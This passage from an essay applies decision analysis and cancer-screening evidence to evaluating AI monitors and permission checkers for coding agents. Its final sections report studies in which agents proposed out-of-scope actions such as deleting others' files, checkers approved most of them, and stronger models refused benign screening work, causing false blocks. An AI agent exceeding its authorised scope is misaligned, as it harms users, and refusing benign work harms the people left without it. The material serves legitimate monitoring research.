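Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, match measures of accuracy to the decisions they inform. When a developer knows in advance how many cases it can act on, they recommend recall or precision among that many top-scoring cases. AUC suits a developer that will have a limit but doesn't yet know it. If there is no limit and the harm from each kind of error is known, they recommend net benefit, which is the value of the catches minus the harm from the false alarms. If the harm is uncertain, they recommend averaging the losses over the plausible range.

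Under this scheme, a developer with a fixed team of auditors should compare monitors by recall at the current audit budget, while a developer who can still hire auditors should compare each monitor's net value at its own best threshold. AUC is not well suited to either comparison.

AUC also has a less visible drawback, which the statistician David Hand pointed out in 2009. If a model's scores are accurate probabilities, its AUC is equivalent to an average of its losses over many possible thresholds, with weights that come from the model's own distribution of scores. Flores and colleagues explain that how much a miss matters compared with a false alarm then effectively depends on the model being evaluated. So AUC in effect weighs these errors differently for two monitors with different score distributions.

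Flores and colleagues use the example of preventing breast cancer with the drug tamoxifen. Experts have proposed risk thresholds for it between 1.66% and 3%. The paper compares four models, one of them tuned for a 2% threshold. The tuned model had an AUC of 0.591, below the best model's 0.606, and the highest average loss over all thresholds (0.193, compared with about 0.155 for the others). Within the proposed range, it had the lowest loss (0.0123, compared with 0.0153). These losses depend partly on whether the predicted probabilities are accurate, which doesn't matter to a developer who uses scores only to rank actions. The example is therefore stronger evidence for measuring performance in the relevant range than for any particular measure of ranking.

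Partial AUC is a compromise that measures the area under only part of the ROC curve, such as false positive rates from 0 to 5%. Dividing that area by the width of the range gives the average recall over those budgets. This average can still hide a crossing between two ROC curves. For example, between 0 and 5%, the second monitor above is better at some budgets and the third is better at others.

Partial AUC and recall at a single false positive rate can also lead to different conclusions. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* describes an early comparison of CT scans read with and without the patient's clinical history. The two ROC curves differed significantly at a false positive rate of exactly 10% but not over the whole range from 0 to 10%.

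Recall at the budget is the most direct of the three measures, but the easiest to misjudge from a small test, because it depends on the few benign actions that score highest. Reporting it at several plausible budgets, such as 0.5%, 1% and 3%, would reveal most crossings. Many researchers still report only a general measure. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024, and found that accuracy, which treats all errors as equally bad, was the most common measure at two of them. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), which tests ways of detecting deception from a model's internal states, uses AUC as its main measure and leaves performance under strict false positive limits to later work. That is reasonable for learning what the internal states contain, but a developer cannot work out an audit budget from the result.

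### Why a slightly better monitor can be worth nothing

The value of discrimination rises nonlinearly. The next table uses the equal-variance model again, with $20 audits and the best threshold for each monitor.

| d′ | AUC | Best audit budget | Daily net value | Gain from the last half unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0% | $0 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 5.1% | $0.26 million | $0.26 million |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 11.6% | $1.91 million | $1.65 million |
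| 1.5 | 0.86 | 11.3% | $3.88 million | $1.97 million |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 8.9% | $5.65 million | $1.77 million |
| 2.5 | 0.96 | 6.3% | $7.08 million | $1.43 million |
| 3.0 | 0.98 | 4.2% | $8.14 million | $1.06 million |

Raising d′ from 0 to 0.5 adds less than a sixth as much value as raising it from 0.5 to 1, and nearly all of that gain comes as d′ approaches 0.5. At a d′ of 0.25, the monitor is worth about $3,000 a day. At 0.1, where its AUC is 0.53, the best policy audits about one action every 1,900 years.

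Without a monitor, auditing a random action brings in $10 on average and costs $20, so the developer audits nothing. A monitor changes that decision only if it produces a likelihood ratio of at least 2, which a very weak monitor almost never does. Whitmeyer (2024) explains the general reason in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*. When people choose among a few options, each option is best over a range of beliefs, so information that moves a belief only slightly within that range is worthless.

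Even a perfectly accurate risk estimate may not improve a decision. *Interpreting relative utility for probabilistic predictions* (Hoessly, 2026) gives the example of five patients who each have a 20% risk of some illness, and a doctor who treats anyone whose risk is above 10%. A model that reports each patient's risk exactly doesn't help a doctor who would have treated all five anyway. Knowing which patient will fall ill would help, but better estimates of the same risks can't provide that.

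The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a broader version in 1984. Under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero, even when the decision maker can adjust a choice gradually. A little information leads to a small adjustment, which gains almost nothing because the payoff is nearly flat around the best choice. If more information is eventually useful, its value must therefore rise at an increasing rate for a while. When each unit of information has a price, buyers therefore purchase either a substantial amount or none. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) extended the theorem and examined its conditions.

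When a monitor is very weak, small improvements in discrimination bring almost no benefit, so a trial that makes a small improvement and finds no benefit is poor evidence that a larger one would fail too. In the table, the gain per half unit of d′ peaks between 1.0 and 1.5. The monitor in the running example, at 0.95, is already past the range where small improvements have almost no effect.

The theorem has exceptions that matter for monitoring. Chade and Schlee show that it can fail when the decision maker is initially indifferent between two options, since the slightest evidence then settles the choice. For example, if an audit cost $10, auditing a random action would exactly break even, and a monitor with a d′ of only 0.1 would be worth about $400,000 a day. A fixed audit budget has a similar effect. If auditors must check 10,000 actions a day, they have no reason to prefer one action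 to another without a monitor, so even faint evidence helps them choose. With a d′ of 0.1, they would catch 0.13 attacks a day instead of 0.10, saving $30,000 a day.

Whitmeyer also objects that the result depends on how the information arrives. If the decision maker can choose the most useful form for a given amount of information, the first small amount always has some value. For a monitor, this would favour learning to recognise one rare kind of attack almost with certainty over moving every score slightly in the right direction. Both might raise the AUC by the same small amount, but only the first would produce scores high enough to justify an audit.

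Doctors use a practical version of the same idea. In 1980, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer described two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower one, called the testing threshold, and should treat without testing above the higher one. A test is worthwhile only between the two, because outside that range its result wouldn't change what the doctor does.

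The same calculation works for a monitor if scoring is free and the threshold is fixed to flag 1% of benign actions. A monitor with an AUC of 0.75 is worth using when between 2.4 and 22 of every million actions are attacks. Below that range, the audits cost more than they save, and above it, auditing everything is better. An AUC of 0.85 widens the range to between 1 and 25 per million. If scoring costs 10 cents an action, the lower limit for the weaker monitor rises to 3.5 per million.

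### Pricing a better monitor by the action

A better monitor often costs more per action it scores, and most of those actions are benign. Medical researchers face this problem when they consider adding a blood test or a genetic marker to a risk model. *Evaluating Risk Prediction with Data Collection Costs* (Baker, 2024) uses the test tradeoff, which is the smallest number of tests per true positive at which the prediction has a positive net value. Researchers then judge whether one correct prediction is worth that many tests. For example, 3,000 invasive tests for each correctly predicted cancer may suggest that the prediction is not worthwhile.

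To compare two monitors, the developer first calculates how much more net value the better one produces, not counting the cost of scoring. The test tradeoff is the number of actions scored divided by that gain, measured in catches. In the running example, with the best thresholds, raising the AUC from 0.75 to 0.85 adds $2.02 million a day for a million actions scored. A catch saves $1 million, so the gain is 2.02 catches and the test tradeoff is about 495,000 actions per catch. The better monitor is therefore worth up to $2.02 more per action, or $1.10 if the audit budget stays at 1%.

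Baker (2018), in *Simple Decision-Analytic Functions of the AUC*, gives an approximation that needs only the base rate π and the two AUCs:

test tradeoff ≈ 1 / (π × [H(AUC₂) − H(AUC₁)]), where H(AUC) = AUC − √((1 − AUC)/2).

The formula gives about 557,000 for the running example, which is close enough for a first estimate. Like any formula based on AUC, it will be misleading if the improvement is in a part of the curve that the developer doesn't use.

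Whether the number of tests needed is acceptable depends on the price of each test. Baker applied the formula to a breast cancer model with seven added genetic markers and found that each correct prediction would require 7,200 sets of markers. At $500 a set, that comes to $3.6 million, and Baker concluded that the markers were probably not worth collecting. By contrast, *Decision curve analysis for quantifying the additional benefit of a new marker* describes a heart disease model that would need cholesterol results for more than 300 patients to avoid one unnecessary catheterisation. That is easy to justify because most patients already have a cholesterol result and the test is cheap.

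Because attacks are rare, a monitor scores hundreds of thousands of actions per catch, so keeping scoring cheap matters even more. In the running example, an extra cent per action adds about $5,000 per catch, and an extra dollar adds about $495,000. Both are less than the $1 million that a catch saves, but an extra $3 per action would cost more than that.

The test tradeoff is calculated by dividing by the difference between the two monitors, so it is very sensitive to errors when the improvement is small. *A simplified MyProstateScore2.0 for high-grade prostate cancer* compares an 18-gene test with a cheaper seven-gene test. In one version of the comparison, doctors would need about 229 of the 18-gene tests for each additional true positive. With 1–2% uncertainty from choices in preparing the data, that number ranged from 126 to 1,369.

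A developer would face the same difficulty with a small gain in AUC. Suppose a test shows that a new monitor raises AUC from 0.75 to 0.77, give or take 0.01. By Baker's formula, the tradeoff could be from 1.9 million to 5.8 million actions per catch, and the most the developer should pay for the improvement could be from 17 to 52 cents an action.

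## Cancer screening, where both investments have been measured

Researchers have measured both investments in bowel cancer screening. National programmes have raised or lowered the threshold of an existing test, and companies and universities have developed new tests to replace it. For each change, the researchers counted the cancers found and the extra examinations needed.

### A stool test and a scarce examination

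The existing test is the faecal immunochemical test (FIT), a newer check for blood in stool than the guaiac test, whose sixth repetition caused much argument. People post a small stool sample to a laboratory, which measures its concentration of haemoglobin, the red protein in blood, in micrograms per gram of stool (µg/g). Anyone whose reading reaches the cut-off is invited to a colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and can remove growths.

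FIT corresponds to the monitor, colonoscopy to the audit, and the referral rate (the share of people tested who get a positive result) to the audit budget. According to the New Zealand Government's *Home test will unlock lower bowel screening age* (2026), colonoscopies are the hardest part of the system to expand, because each needs a trained specialist, theatre time and equipment. They also carry a small risk. RIVM's *Monitor Dutch colorectal cancer screening programme 2024* (2025) records complications in 194 of 59,576 colonoscopies, two of them fatal.

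Most screening studies offer a colonoscopy only to people who test positive, so they cannot directly count what the test missed. *Variation in diagnostic performance of fecal immunochemical test (FIT) by cutoffs* (Ola, Seum and colleagues, 2026) used a German study in which all 7,398 participants had both FIT and colonoscopy. Colonoscopy found cancer in 54 of them and advanced precancerous growths in another 770, together called advanced neoplasms. The paper calculates what FIT would have found at the cut-offs that 30 countries use. The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's figures, gives the extra colonoscopies needed to find each extra advanced neoplasm compared with the row above.

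| Cut-off (µg/g) | Referral rate | Cancers found, of 54 | Share of advanced neoplasms found | Extra colonoscopies per extra neoplasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2.6% | 30 | 15% | – |
| 80 | 3.7% | 41 | 20% | 2 |
| 47 | 5.1% | 43 | 24% | 3 |
| 20 | 8.8% | 48 | 34% | 3 |
| 10 | 15.0% | 52 | 45% | 5 |
| 8.5 | 17.6% | 53 | 49% | 6 |

As in the running example, returns fall slowly as the cut-off comes down, and for a similar reason. Under the normal model, these figures give FIT a d′ of 1.1 to 1.25 for advanced neoplasms, not far above the example monitor's 0.95. Many growths hardly bleed, so people who have them get readings like those of healthy people. FIT is much better at finding cancer itself, with a d′ of 2 to 3.

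The base rates are very different, though. About one participant in nine had an advanced neoplasm, while one action in 100,000 is an attack. Even at the lowest cut-off, almost a third of the colonoscopies would find something. The screening results are therefore a better guide to how thresholds and detectors trade against each other than to the precision a developer can expect.

### The Dutch programme raises its cut-off

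The Netherlands began national screening in 2014 with a cut-off of 15 µg/g. After pilot studies, planners expected 60% of people to take part, 6.4% of them to test positive and 51.6% of colonoscopies to find an advanced neoplasm. Toes-Zoutendijk, van Leerdam and colleagues (2017) report in *Real-time monitoring of results during first year of Dutch colorectal cancer screening* that about 71% took part, an age-adjusted 10.6% of them tested positive, and 42.1% of colonoscopies found an advanced neoplasm. Waiting times grew, and the country had no spare colonoscopy capacity.

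The problem arose partly because the pilots had used another brand of FIT. The programme set the same cut-off in micrograms, but the manufacturers may also have changed the fluid that preserves the samples, which would alter the readings. The threshold that worked in the pilots produced a different referral rate in the national programme, and this was visible only in the weekly figures.

Analysts compared three ways to reduce demand: raising the cut-off, postponing screening for some age groups, and not screening older people. Raising the cut-off reduced the number of prevented deaths the least, so the programme moved it to 47 µg/g in mid-2014. The referral rate fell to 6.7% and precision rose to 49.1%. Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues argue that capacity was not the only reason for the change, since the original cut-off was also producing more false alarms than the Dutch Health Council had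 intended.

If the cut-off had already been 47 in the first half of the year, 6,433 of the 15,802 positive results (about 40%) would have been negative. The programme would have missed 132 of the 911 cancers it found (14.5%) and 1,351 of the 4,319 advanced adenomas, the most common kind of advanced precancerous growth. Referrals with readings between 15 and 47 yielded one cancer for every 49 people, compared with one for every 12 above 47.

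Some of the missed cancers appeared later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative test and before the next invitation. *Incidence of interval colorectal cancer after negative result* (Toes-Zoutendijk, Kooyker and colleagues, 2019) reports 9.5 interval cancers over two years per 10,000 people with a negative result at the lower cut-off, and 13.8 at the higher one. Recall, estimated from the interval cancers and those found by screening, fell from 90.5% to 82.9%.

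This method can overstate recall because some missed cancers take longer than two years to appear. The German study avoids that problem but included only 54 cancers. Its recall estimates at the same two cut-offs are 90.7% and 79.6%, so the two methods give roughly similar results despite having different weaknesses.

A second round of testing recovered part of the loss. *The second round of the Dutch colorectal cancer screening program* (Kooyker, Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues, 2020) followed people whose first test used either cut-off and whose second test, two years later, used 47 µg/g.

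| Advanced neoplasms found per 1,000 people | First cut-off 15 µg/g | First cut-off 47 µg/g |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 43.3 | 31.5 |
| Second round | 9.3 | 14.1 |
| Both rounds | 52.6 | 45.6 |

The second round closed about two-fifths of the gap. For cancer alone, the totals were 7.5 and 6.9 per 1,000, a difference that was not statistically significant. A strict threshold does less harm when the test is repeated and the growth is still there to find. A developer can count on this only if a missed attack leaves evidence that a later check could detect before the damage is done.

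Readings just below the cut-off were also informative. Among people with a negative first-round result between 15 and 46 µg/g, 120 per 1,000 had advanced neoplasms detected in the second round, compared with 15 per 1,000 among everyone tested twice at the higher cut-off. Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues had suggested varying the time between tests according to the previous reading, which would use this information without lowering the cut-off for everyone.

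The programme's precision has fallen as screening has succeeded. According to RIVM, about 1.5 million people took part in 2024, and 4.5% of those with a valid result were referred. Colonoscopy found an advanced neoplasm in 31.4% of those examined, down from 36.8% in 2020. Both percentages include advanced serrated polyps, another kind of precancerous growth, which the 2014 figure of 49.1% did not. In 2024, precision was 37.0% for first-time participants and 30.1% for the rest, because earlier rounds had already found and removed many of the growths.

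Estimated recall for cancer also fell, from 78.3% in 2017 to 73.1% in 2021. Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues had predicted such a fall. The first round finds cancers that have built up over years, and later rounds find fewer, while the number of interval cancers stays about the same. The first-round figure of 82.9% was therefore higher than the recall to expect once the programme was established.

### England lowers its cut-off

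England, by contrast, is lowering its cut-off. In January 2026, it announced a reduction from 120 to 80 µg/g, to be completed nationwide by March 2028. The new cut-off will still be 70% higher than the Dutch one. According to the UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026), the committee recommended a more sensitive threshold in 2018, and the gradual introduction gives screening centres time to recruit staff.

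Modelling by the University of Sheffield for the government predicts 36% more positive results, 663 more cancers and 2,017 more high-risk polyps found each year and, after 25 years, 867 fewer deaths from bowel cancer a year. Newswav's *NHS bowel cancer screening shake-up in a bid to catch cases earlier* puts the extra work at about 34,000 colonoscopies a year, or roughly 51 for each additional cancer. By contrast, the RCGP, the professional body for British family doctors, reports that the programme referred 83,112 people in 2023–24 and found 5,320 cancers, or about one for every 16 referrals.

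Finding each additional cancer therefore takes about three times as many examinations as finding the average one, but the change may still be worth making. NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* (2026) estimates that earlier treatment and prevention will save £32 million a year. Much of the benefit should come from removing polyps before they become cancers, and a count of cancers does not include that benefit.

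The trade-off looks much better in the German data, where lowering the cut-off from 120 to 80 finds 11 more cancers for about 80 more colonoscopies. But 11 cancers are too few for a reliable ratio. The English programme also invites people every two years, so earlier rounds have probably removed many of the cases that are easiest to find. Similarly, a developer who estimates the value of a lower threshold from a one-off test set could overestimate it.

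New Zealand now uses two cut-offs for the FIT. Since July 2026, most patients referred by their family doctors with bowel symptoms have taken the test before any colonoscopy, and the government has set a lower cut-off for them than for people in routine screening. This follows the likelihood-ratio rule, because people with symptoms are more likely to have the disease. Many of these patients previously went straight onto the colonoscopy waiting list. The New Zealand Government's *Bowel screening age drops to 56 from today* (2026) reports that colonoscopy referrals for people with symptoms are expected to fall by up to 30%, which would free specialists to examine more people from routine screening.

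Sweden's two cut-offs, 40 µg/g for women and 80 for men, serve a different purpose. Ola and colleagues explain that the cut-offs may reduce the difference in recall between the sexes but will widen the difference in precision. In the German study, 13.6% of men and 8.8% of women had an advanced neoplasm. A programme designed only to find as much disease as possible per colonoscopy would probably not give women the lower cut-off.

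### Stool DNA and RNA tests

Other researchers have tried to improve the test itself. The multitarget stool DNA test combines a haemoglobin measurement with markers in DNA from the stool. Its makers paid for a study of 20,176 American adults, who all had a colonoscopy as well. The latest version found 93.9% of cancers, while FIT at 20 µg/g found 67.3%. A rival test combines FIT with eight RNA measurements and a question about smoking. In its own study, it found 94% of cancers and FIT found 78%.

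Both new tests also raised many more false alarms than FIT. The false positive rate was 9.4% for the DNA test, compared with 5.2% for FIT, and 12% for the RNA test, compared with 4% for FIT. In a commentary in ACP Gastroenterology Monthly's *A next-generation mt-sDNA test had 94% sensitivity for colorectal cancer* (2024), the physicians Sander Veldhuyzen van Zanten and Ernst Kuipers calculated that 13.4% of people would need a colonoscopy after the DNA test and 7.4% after FIT. They asked whether the DNA test was really better or just had a more lenient cut-off.

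A new detector should be compared with the old one at the same referral rate. Otherwise, a new test with a lenient cut-off can appear to beat an old one with a strict cut-off even if both have the same ROC curve. For a monitor, this means comparing recall at the same audit budget. Veldhuyzen van Zanten and Kuipers wanted screening tests compared at a range of referral rates.

Some researchers match false positive rates instead, which is nearly the same when attacks are rare. The difference is larger in bowel screening. A test that finds ten percentage points more of the advanced neoplasms, with no more false alarms, increases the share of tested people who are referred by about one percentage point.

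Seum, Niedermaier and colleagues at the German Cancer Research Center applied the rule using the study in which everyone had a colonoscopy. Their 2024 paper, *Next-Generation Multitarget Stool DNA vs Fecal Immunochemical Test in Colorectal Cancer Screening*, lowered the FIT cut-off to 11.7 µg/g, which gave the same false positive rate as the DNA test. FIT then found slightly more of the cancers than the DNA test (94.7% compared with 93.9%) but fewer of the advanced precancerous growths (38.3% compared with 43.4%).

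*Lowering fecal immunochemical test positivity threshold vs multitarget stool RNA testing* (Niedermaier, Seum and colleagues, 2024) does the same for the RNA test, with the FIT cut-off lowered to 8.8 µg/g to match the RNA test's 17% referral rate. At that cut-off, FIT found 94.9% of cancers and 44.7% of advanced adenomas, compared with 94.4% and 45.9% for the RNA test, according to HealthDay's *Research indicates lowering FIT positivity thresholds improves sensitivity* (2024). On this evidence, the RNA test's whole advantage in finding cancer came from the threshold.

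The weakness of both reanalyses is that they compare different people. The German participants never took the DNA or RNA test, and the American ones took a different brand of FIT. This matters a great deal for the DNA test, because at a cut-off of 20 µg/g, FIT found 67% of cancers in the American study and 89% in the German one, with nearly the same false positive rate. Something besides the cut-off, such as the brand of test or the kinds of cancer, made cancers easier to find in Germany, and it might have helped the DNA test as well.

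The normal model gives a rough estimate, within each American study, of what FIT would have found at the new test's false positive rate.

| | DNA test study | RNA test study |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by FIT at its usual cut-off | 67% | 78% |
| Estimate for FIT at the new test's false positive rate, same study | 78% | 91% |
| FIT with a lower cut-off, German study | 95% | 95% |
| Cancers found by the new test | 94% | 94% |

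For the RNA test, the two approaches agree fairly well. Moving the threshold accounts for nearly all of the test's advantage. The remaining three points are well within the margin of error, since the review *Evolution of colorectal cancer screening technologies and health economic evaluation* gives a 95% confidence interval of 81% to 99% for the test's recall.

They disagree about the DNA test. In the American study, the threshold explains only about 10 of the 27 percentage points, which suggests that the DNA test discriminates better. Veldhuyzen van Zanten and Kuipers also expected some advantage to remain. They noted that the study's data would allow a direct comparison at equal referral rates, which would be much stronger evidence than the German reanalysis or an estimate from the normal model.

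Even if the stool DNA test is more accurate, the improvement has to be worth the extra cost. Seum and colleagues put the cost of a DNA test at 20 times that of a FIT. If the DNA test finds 16 percentage points more of the cancers at the same false positive rate, the test tradeoff in the American study is about 1,300 DNA tests for each additional cancer. For advanced precancerous growths, it is more favourable, at roughly 100 tests for each additional growth. Without the adjustment for the threshold, the tradeoff for cancer would be about 770 tests, which would make the DNA test look considerably cheaper per additional cancer than it is.

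Lowering the FIT cut-off requires more colonoscopies but no new laboratory method. Seum and colleagues conclude that it may be a much more economical way to find more cancers. Their conclusion is convincing for a health system with spare colonoscopy capacity, but it doesn't help one in the position of the Netherlands in 2014, which would have needed a test that found more disease without more referrals.

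### A paired trial in the Netherlands

Dutch researchers have since tried to build such a test. Their multitarget FIT measures haemoglobin and two other proteins. In an early study of 1,284 people, it found 42.9% of advanced neoplasms, compared with 37.3% for ordinary FIT at the same false positive rate of 3.4%. Under the normal model, that is a gain of about 0.15 in d′. The formula for exchanging discrimination for audits implies that the new test could match ordinary FIT's recall with about 28% fewer false alarms.

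Wisse, de Klaver and colleagues (2024), in *The multitarget faecal immunochemical test for improving stool-based colorectal cancer screening programmes*, then compared the two tests within the national programme. In this paired trial, each of 13,187 people gave samples for both tests from the same bowel movement, so differences between populations could not affect the comparison. Anyone positive on either test received a referral.

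| | Ordinary FIT (47 µg/g) | Multitarget FIT |
|---|---|---|
| Referral rate | 4.08% | 9.11% |
| People with cancer found | 0.17% | 0.20% |
| People with an advanced adenoma found | 0.86% | 1.64% |
| People with any advanced neoplasm found | 1.21% | 2.27% |

The new test referred more than twice as many people as ordinary FIT, which makes its nearly twofold advantage less impressive than it first appears. It led to 625 more completed colonoscopies and found 140 more people with advanced neoplasms, only three of whom had cancer. Its precision was 27%, compared with 34% for ordinary FIT. Its referral rate of 9.1% was also close to the 10.6% that overwhelmed the Dutch programme in 2014.

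Wisse and colleagues therefore compared the tests again at equal referral rates, and the new test still did better. CRCbioscreen, the company set up to produce it, reports that the new test found at least 17% more advanced adenomas in every scenario. At the tests' own cut-offs, it found 91% more.

The predicted long-term benefit also shrinks if the referral rate stays the same. The new test would reduce bowel cancer cases by 21% compared with the current programme if it used its own cut-off, but by 5% at the current referral rate. Better discrimination alone therefore provides about a quarter of the predicted benefit, and the rest depends on extra colonoscopies.

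A 5% reduction in a common cancer would be valuable, and the paired design makes this stronger evidence than the comparisons between Germany and America. But the Dutch health ministry refused to let the trial use a FIT cut-off of 15 µg/g, so the researchers estimated from older data how ordinary FIT would perform at the higher referral rate. The Netherlands Cancer Institute's *New test for improving population-based colorectal cancer screening* (2024) also discloses that the senior researcher, Gerrit Meijer, co-founded CRCbioscreen.

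In European Scientist's *Better test to detect colorectal cancer early*, Meijer similarly explains the difference between the two predictions, saying that countries with lower FIT cut-offs would gain less from the new test because they already find some of the additional growths it would detect. Likewise, a developer who compares a new monitor with an existing monitor whose threshold is poorly chosen will credit the new one with gains that a better threshold could have provided.

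### AI support in breast screening

Breast screening is a clearer example of better detection. Two radiologists traditionally read each mammogram and decide whether the woman needs further tests. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one with AI support. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

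Recall was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. The false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, so a more lenient threshold cannot explain the difference. Under the normal model, screening without AI would need a false positive rate of about 2.6% to reach the same recall, or about 11 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. Because the women were randomly assigned, differences between them are also unlikely to explain the result. Radiologists had fewer readings to do with AI support.

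The trial tested the whole procedure, so its results don't separate the effects of the risk scores and the marks on the images. They also leave some doubt about the value of the extra recall. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives interval cancer rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. Combined with the recall figures, these rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without.

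AI support thus led to about 1.4 more detections per 1,000 women but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would not have caused symptoms before the next screening, and some might never have. Earlier detection may still help many of these women, but the rise in recall does not measure that benefit. More encouragingly, the group with AI support had fewer interval cancers that were invasive or had grown beyond the smallest size category.

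## What makes an AI monitor tell attacks from ordinary work

In the Swedish trial, AI support raised recall without raising the false positive rate. A developer who wants the same improvement in a monitor can use a stronger model, give it more to read, ask it a different question, write clearer rules or train it on more examples. Some of these changes do little unless another is made first.

### Three permission checkers

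A coding agent normally asks its user before it does anything risky. A permission checker is a monitor that decides in the user's place. It reads the user's request and the agent's proposed action, then allows or blocks the action. Blocking an action counts as flagging it, so blocking an authorised action is a false positive.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the checkers in three widely used agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Each agent did 128 routine tasks, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out old files. A reference answer for each task defined which items the agent could change, and an action that touched anything else was out of scope. Out-of-scope actions count as attacks here, although they arose from ordinary requests and nobody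 intended harm.

The agents proposed 143 out-of-scope actions and 217 authorised ones. In Claude Code, the checkers approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 37% of the authorised ones. The corresponding rates were 80% and 31% in Qwen Code, and 93% and 10% in Codex. Under the normal model, these rates put d′ between −0.3 and 0.2. That is about what guessing would produce, so no threshold would have made the checkers useful on these tasks.

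The checkers did so badly because they lacked the information they needed. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. Under the reference answer, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but this limit isn't in the request. A checker that reads the request therefore has no basis for scoring the deletion of a colleague's file higher than that of the user's own.

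OpenAI's own tests of the Codex checker gave very different results. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the checker caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour and approved 99.1% of a sample of real actions that users had approved. Those rates would give a d′ of about 3.7. The tests used an earlier model, but the difference probably has more to do with the cases, which involve unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. A model can recognise these as risky without knowing the user's private rules. A monitor can therefore be excellent at telling one kind of attack from ordinary work and no better than chance at another.

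### A stronger model

If the input contains evidence that an action is an attack, a stronger model is more likely to notice it, which moves attack scores further from benign ones. *Control Tax*, by Terekhov, Liu and colleagues, found that trusted monitors get steadily better at telling attacks from benign actions as the model's general capability increases. OpenAI reports that more powerful models were better at both detecting risk and working out what the user wanted, but it gives no figures for the comparison.

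Yang and colleagues tested this by sending the recorded requests, unchanged, to a stronger model from the same company. The stronger model missed 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions in Codex, up from 77, and 26 of 35 in Qwen Code, up from 25. Only Claude Code seemed to improve, with misses falling from 10 of 24 to 1.

That improvement came entirely from refusals. Claude Code's checker passes doubtful actions to a second, more careful stage, where the stronger model refused to answer any of the 197 requests. Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict, so every refusal became a block. On 224 authorised actions from another set of tasks, false blocks rose from 23 to 134. Using the stronger model had the same effect as setting the threshold low enough to flag almost anything doubtful.

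A model's refusal to screen an input can give some information about whether the input is harmful. *BioFirewall* (2026) found that when models were asked to screen biological sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins and 7% of the benign sequences, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% and 38%. Counting refusals as alarms instead of leaving them out changes the measured recall by roughly a factor of ten. A developer comparing two monitors should therefore count refusals separately and check how often each model refuses benign work.

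Yang and colleagues also had nine models judge the same 227 actions under one procedure. Miss rates ranged from 29% to 87%. The setting that best separated the two groups missed 29% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 30% of the authorised ones, for a d′ of about 1.1. So the choice of model made some difference even without the rules, perhaps because some models are better at guessing what a user would object to. But that setting was the best of ten on a small sample, so luck probably accounts for some of its lead.

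A stronger model also adds little when the task is easy. *AutoRAS* (2026) compares models that label the failures in 100 records of AI systems at work. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched human labels 94.9% of the time and cost $0.31. GPT-5.4's matched 96.4% of the time and cost $4.89, or about 4.6 cents more per record. If the developer in the running example paid that much more for each action, scoring would cost an extra $46,000 a day. At a 1% audit budget, the stronger model would have to raise d′ by about 0.08 to justify that cost, and we can't tell from accuracy alone whether it would.

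### Clearer rules

Yang and colleagues then supplied the missing rules. They added a statement to each request that gave conditions for what the agent could touch, without listing the permitted items. For example, the agent could touch only files in the development environment that belong to a particular person and project. The checkers then judged the same recorded actions again.

| Checker | Miss rate, without and with rules | False blocks, without and with rules | d′, without and with rules |
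|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, 8% | 42%, 2% | −0.2, 3.5 |
| Codex | 92%, 20–26% | 10%, 3% | −0.1, 2.5–2.7 |
| Qwen Code | 80%, 20% | 29%, 2% | −0.3, 2.9 |

The figures without rules differ slightly from the original ones because the checkers don't always give the same answer twice. The range for Codex covers two runs, and the d′ values are estimates from the normal model.

The statements made out-of-scope actions look more suspicious to the checkers and authorised actions less so. Both error rates fell on the same actions, so the checkers must have moved to a higher ROC curve. Changing the threshold would have lowered one error rate only by raising the other.

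The gain in ordinary use would probably be smaller. Yang and colleagues took the statements from the same reference answers that they used to label the actions, so the rules were complete and correct. They did not test the partial or mistaken rules that most developers would have. The benchmark also deliberately leaves the limits of each task unclear, though unclear permission causes errors outside the benchmark too. In a test described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the checker missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had recognised the danger but wrongly took something the user had said as consent.

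A larger test gave similar results. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, asked 23 models whether synthetic actions broke any of 23 rules, such as a rule against permanently deleting data. One condition gave the models a one-sentence definition of each rule, and the other added examples of what the rule did and didn't cover. The threshold was 0.5 in both. Adding examples raised recall for all 23 models, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, and lowered the false positive rate for 21.

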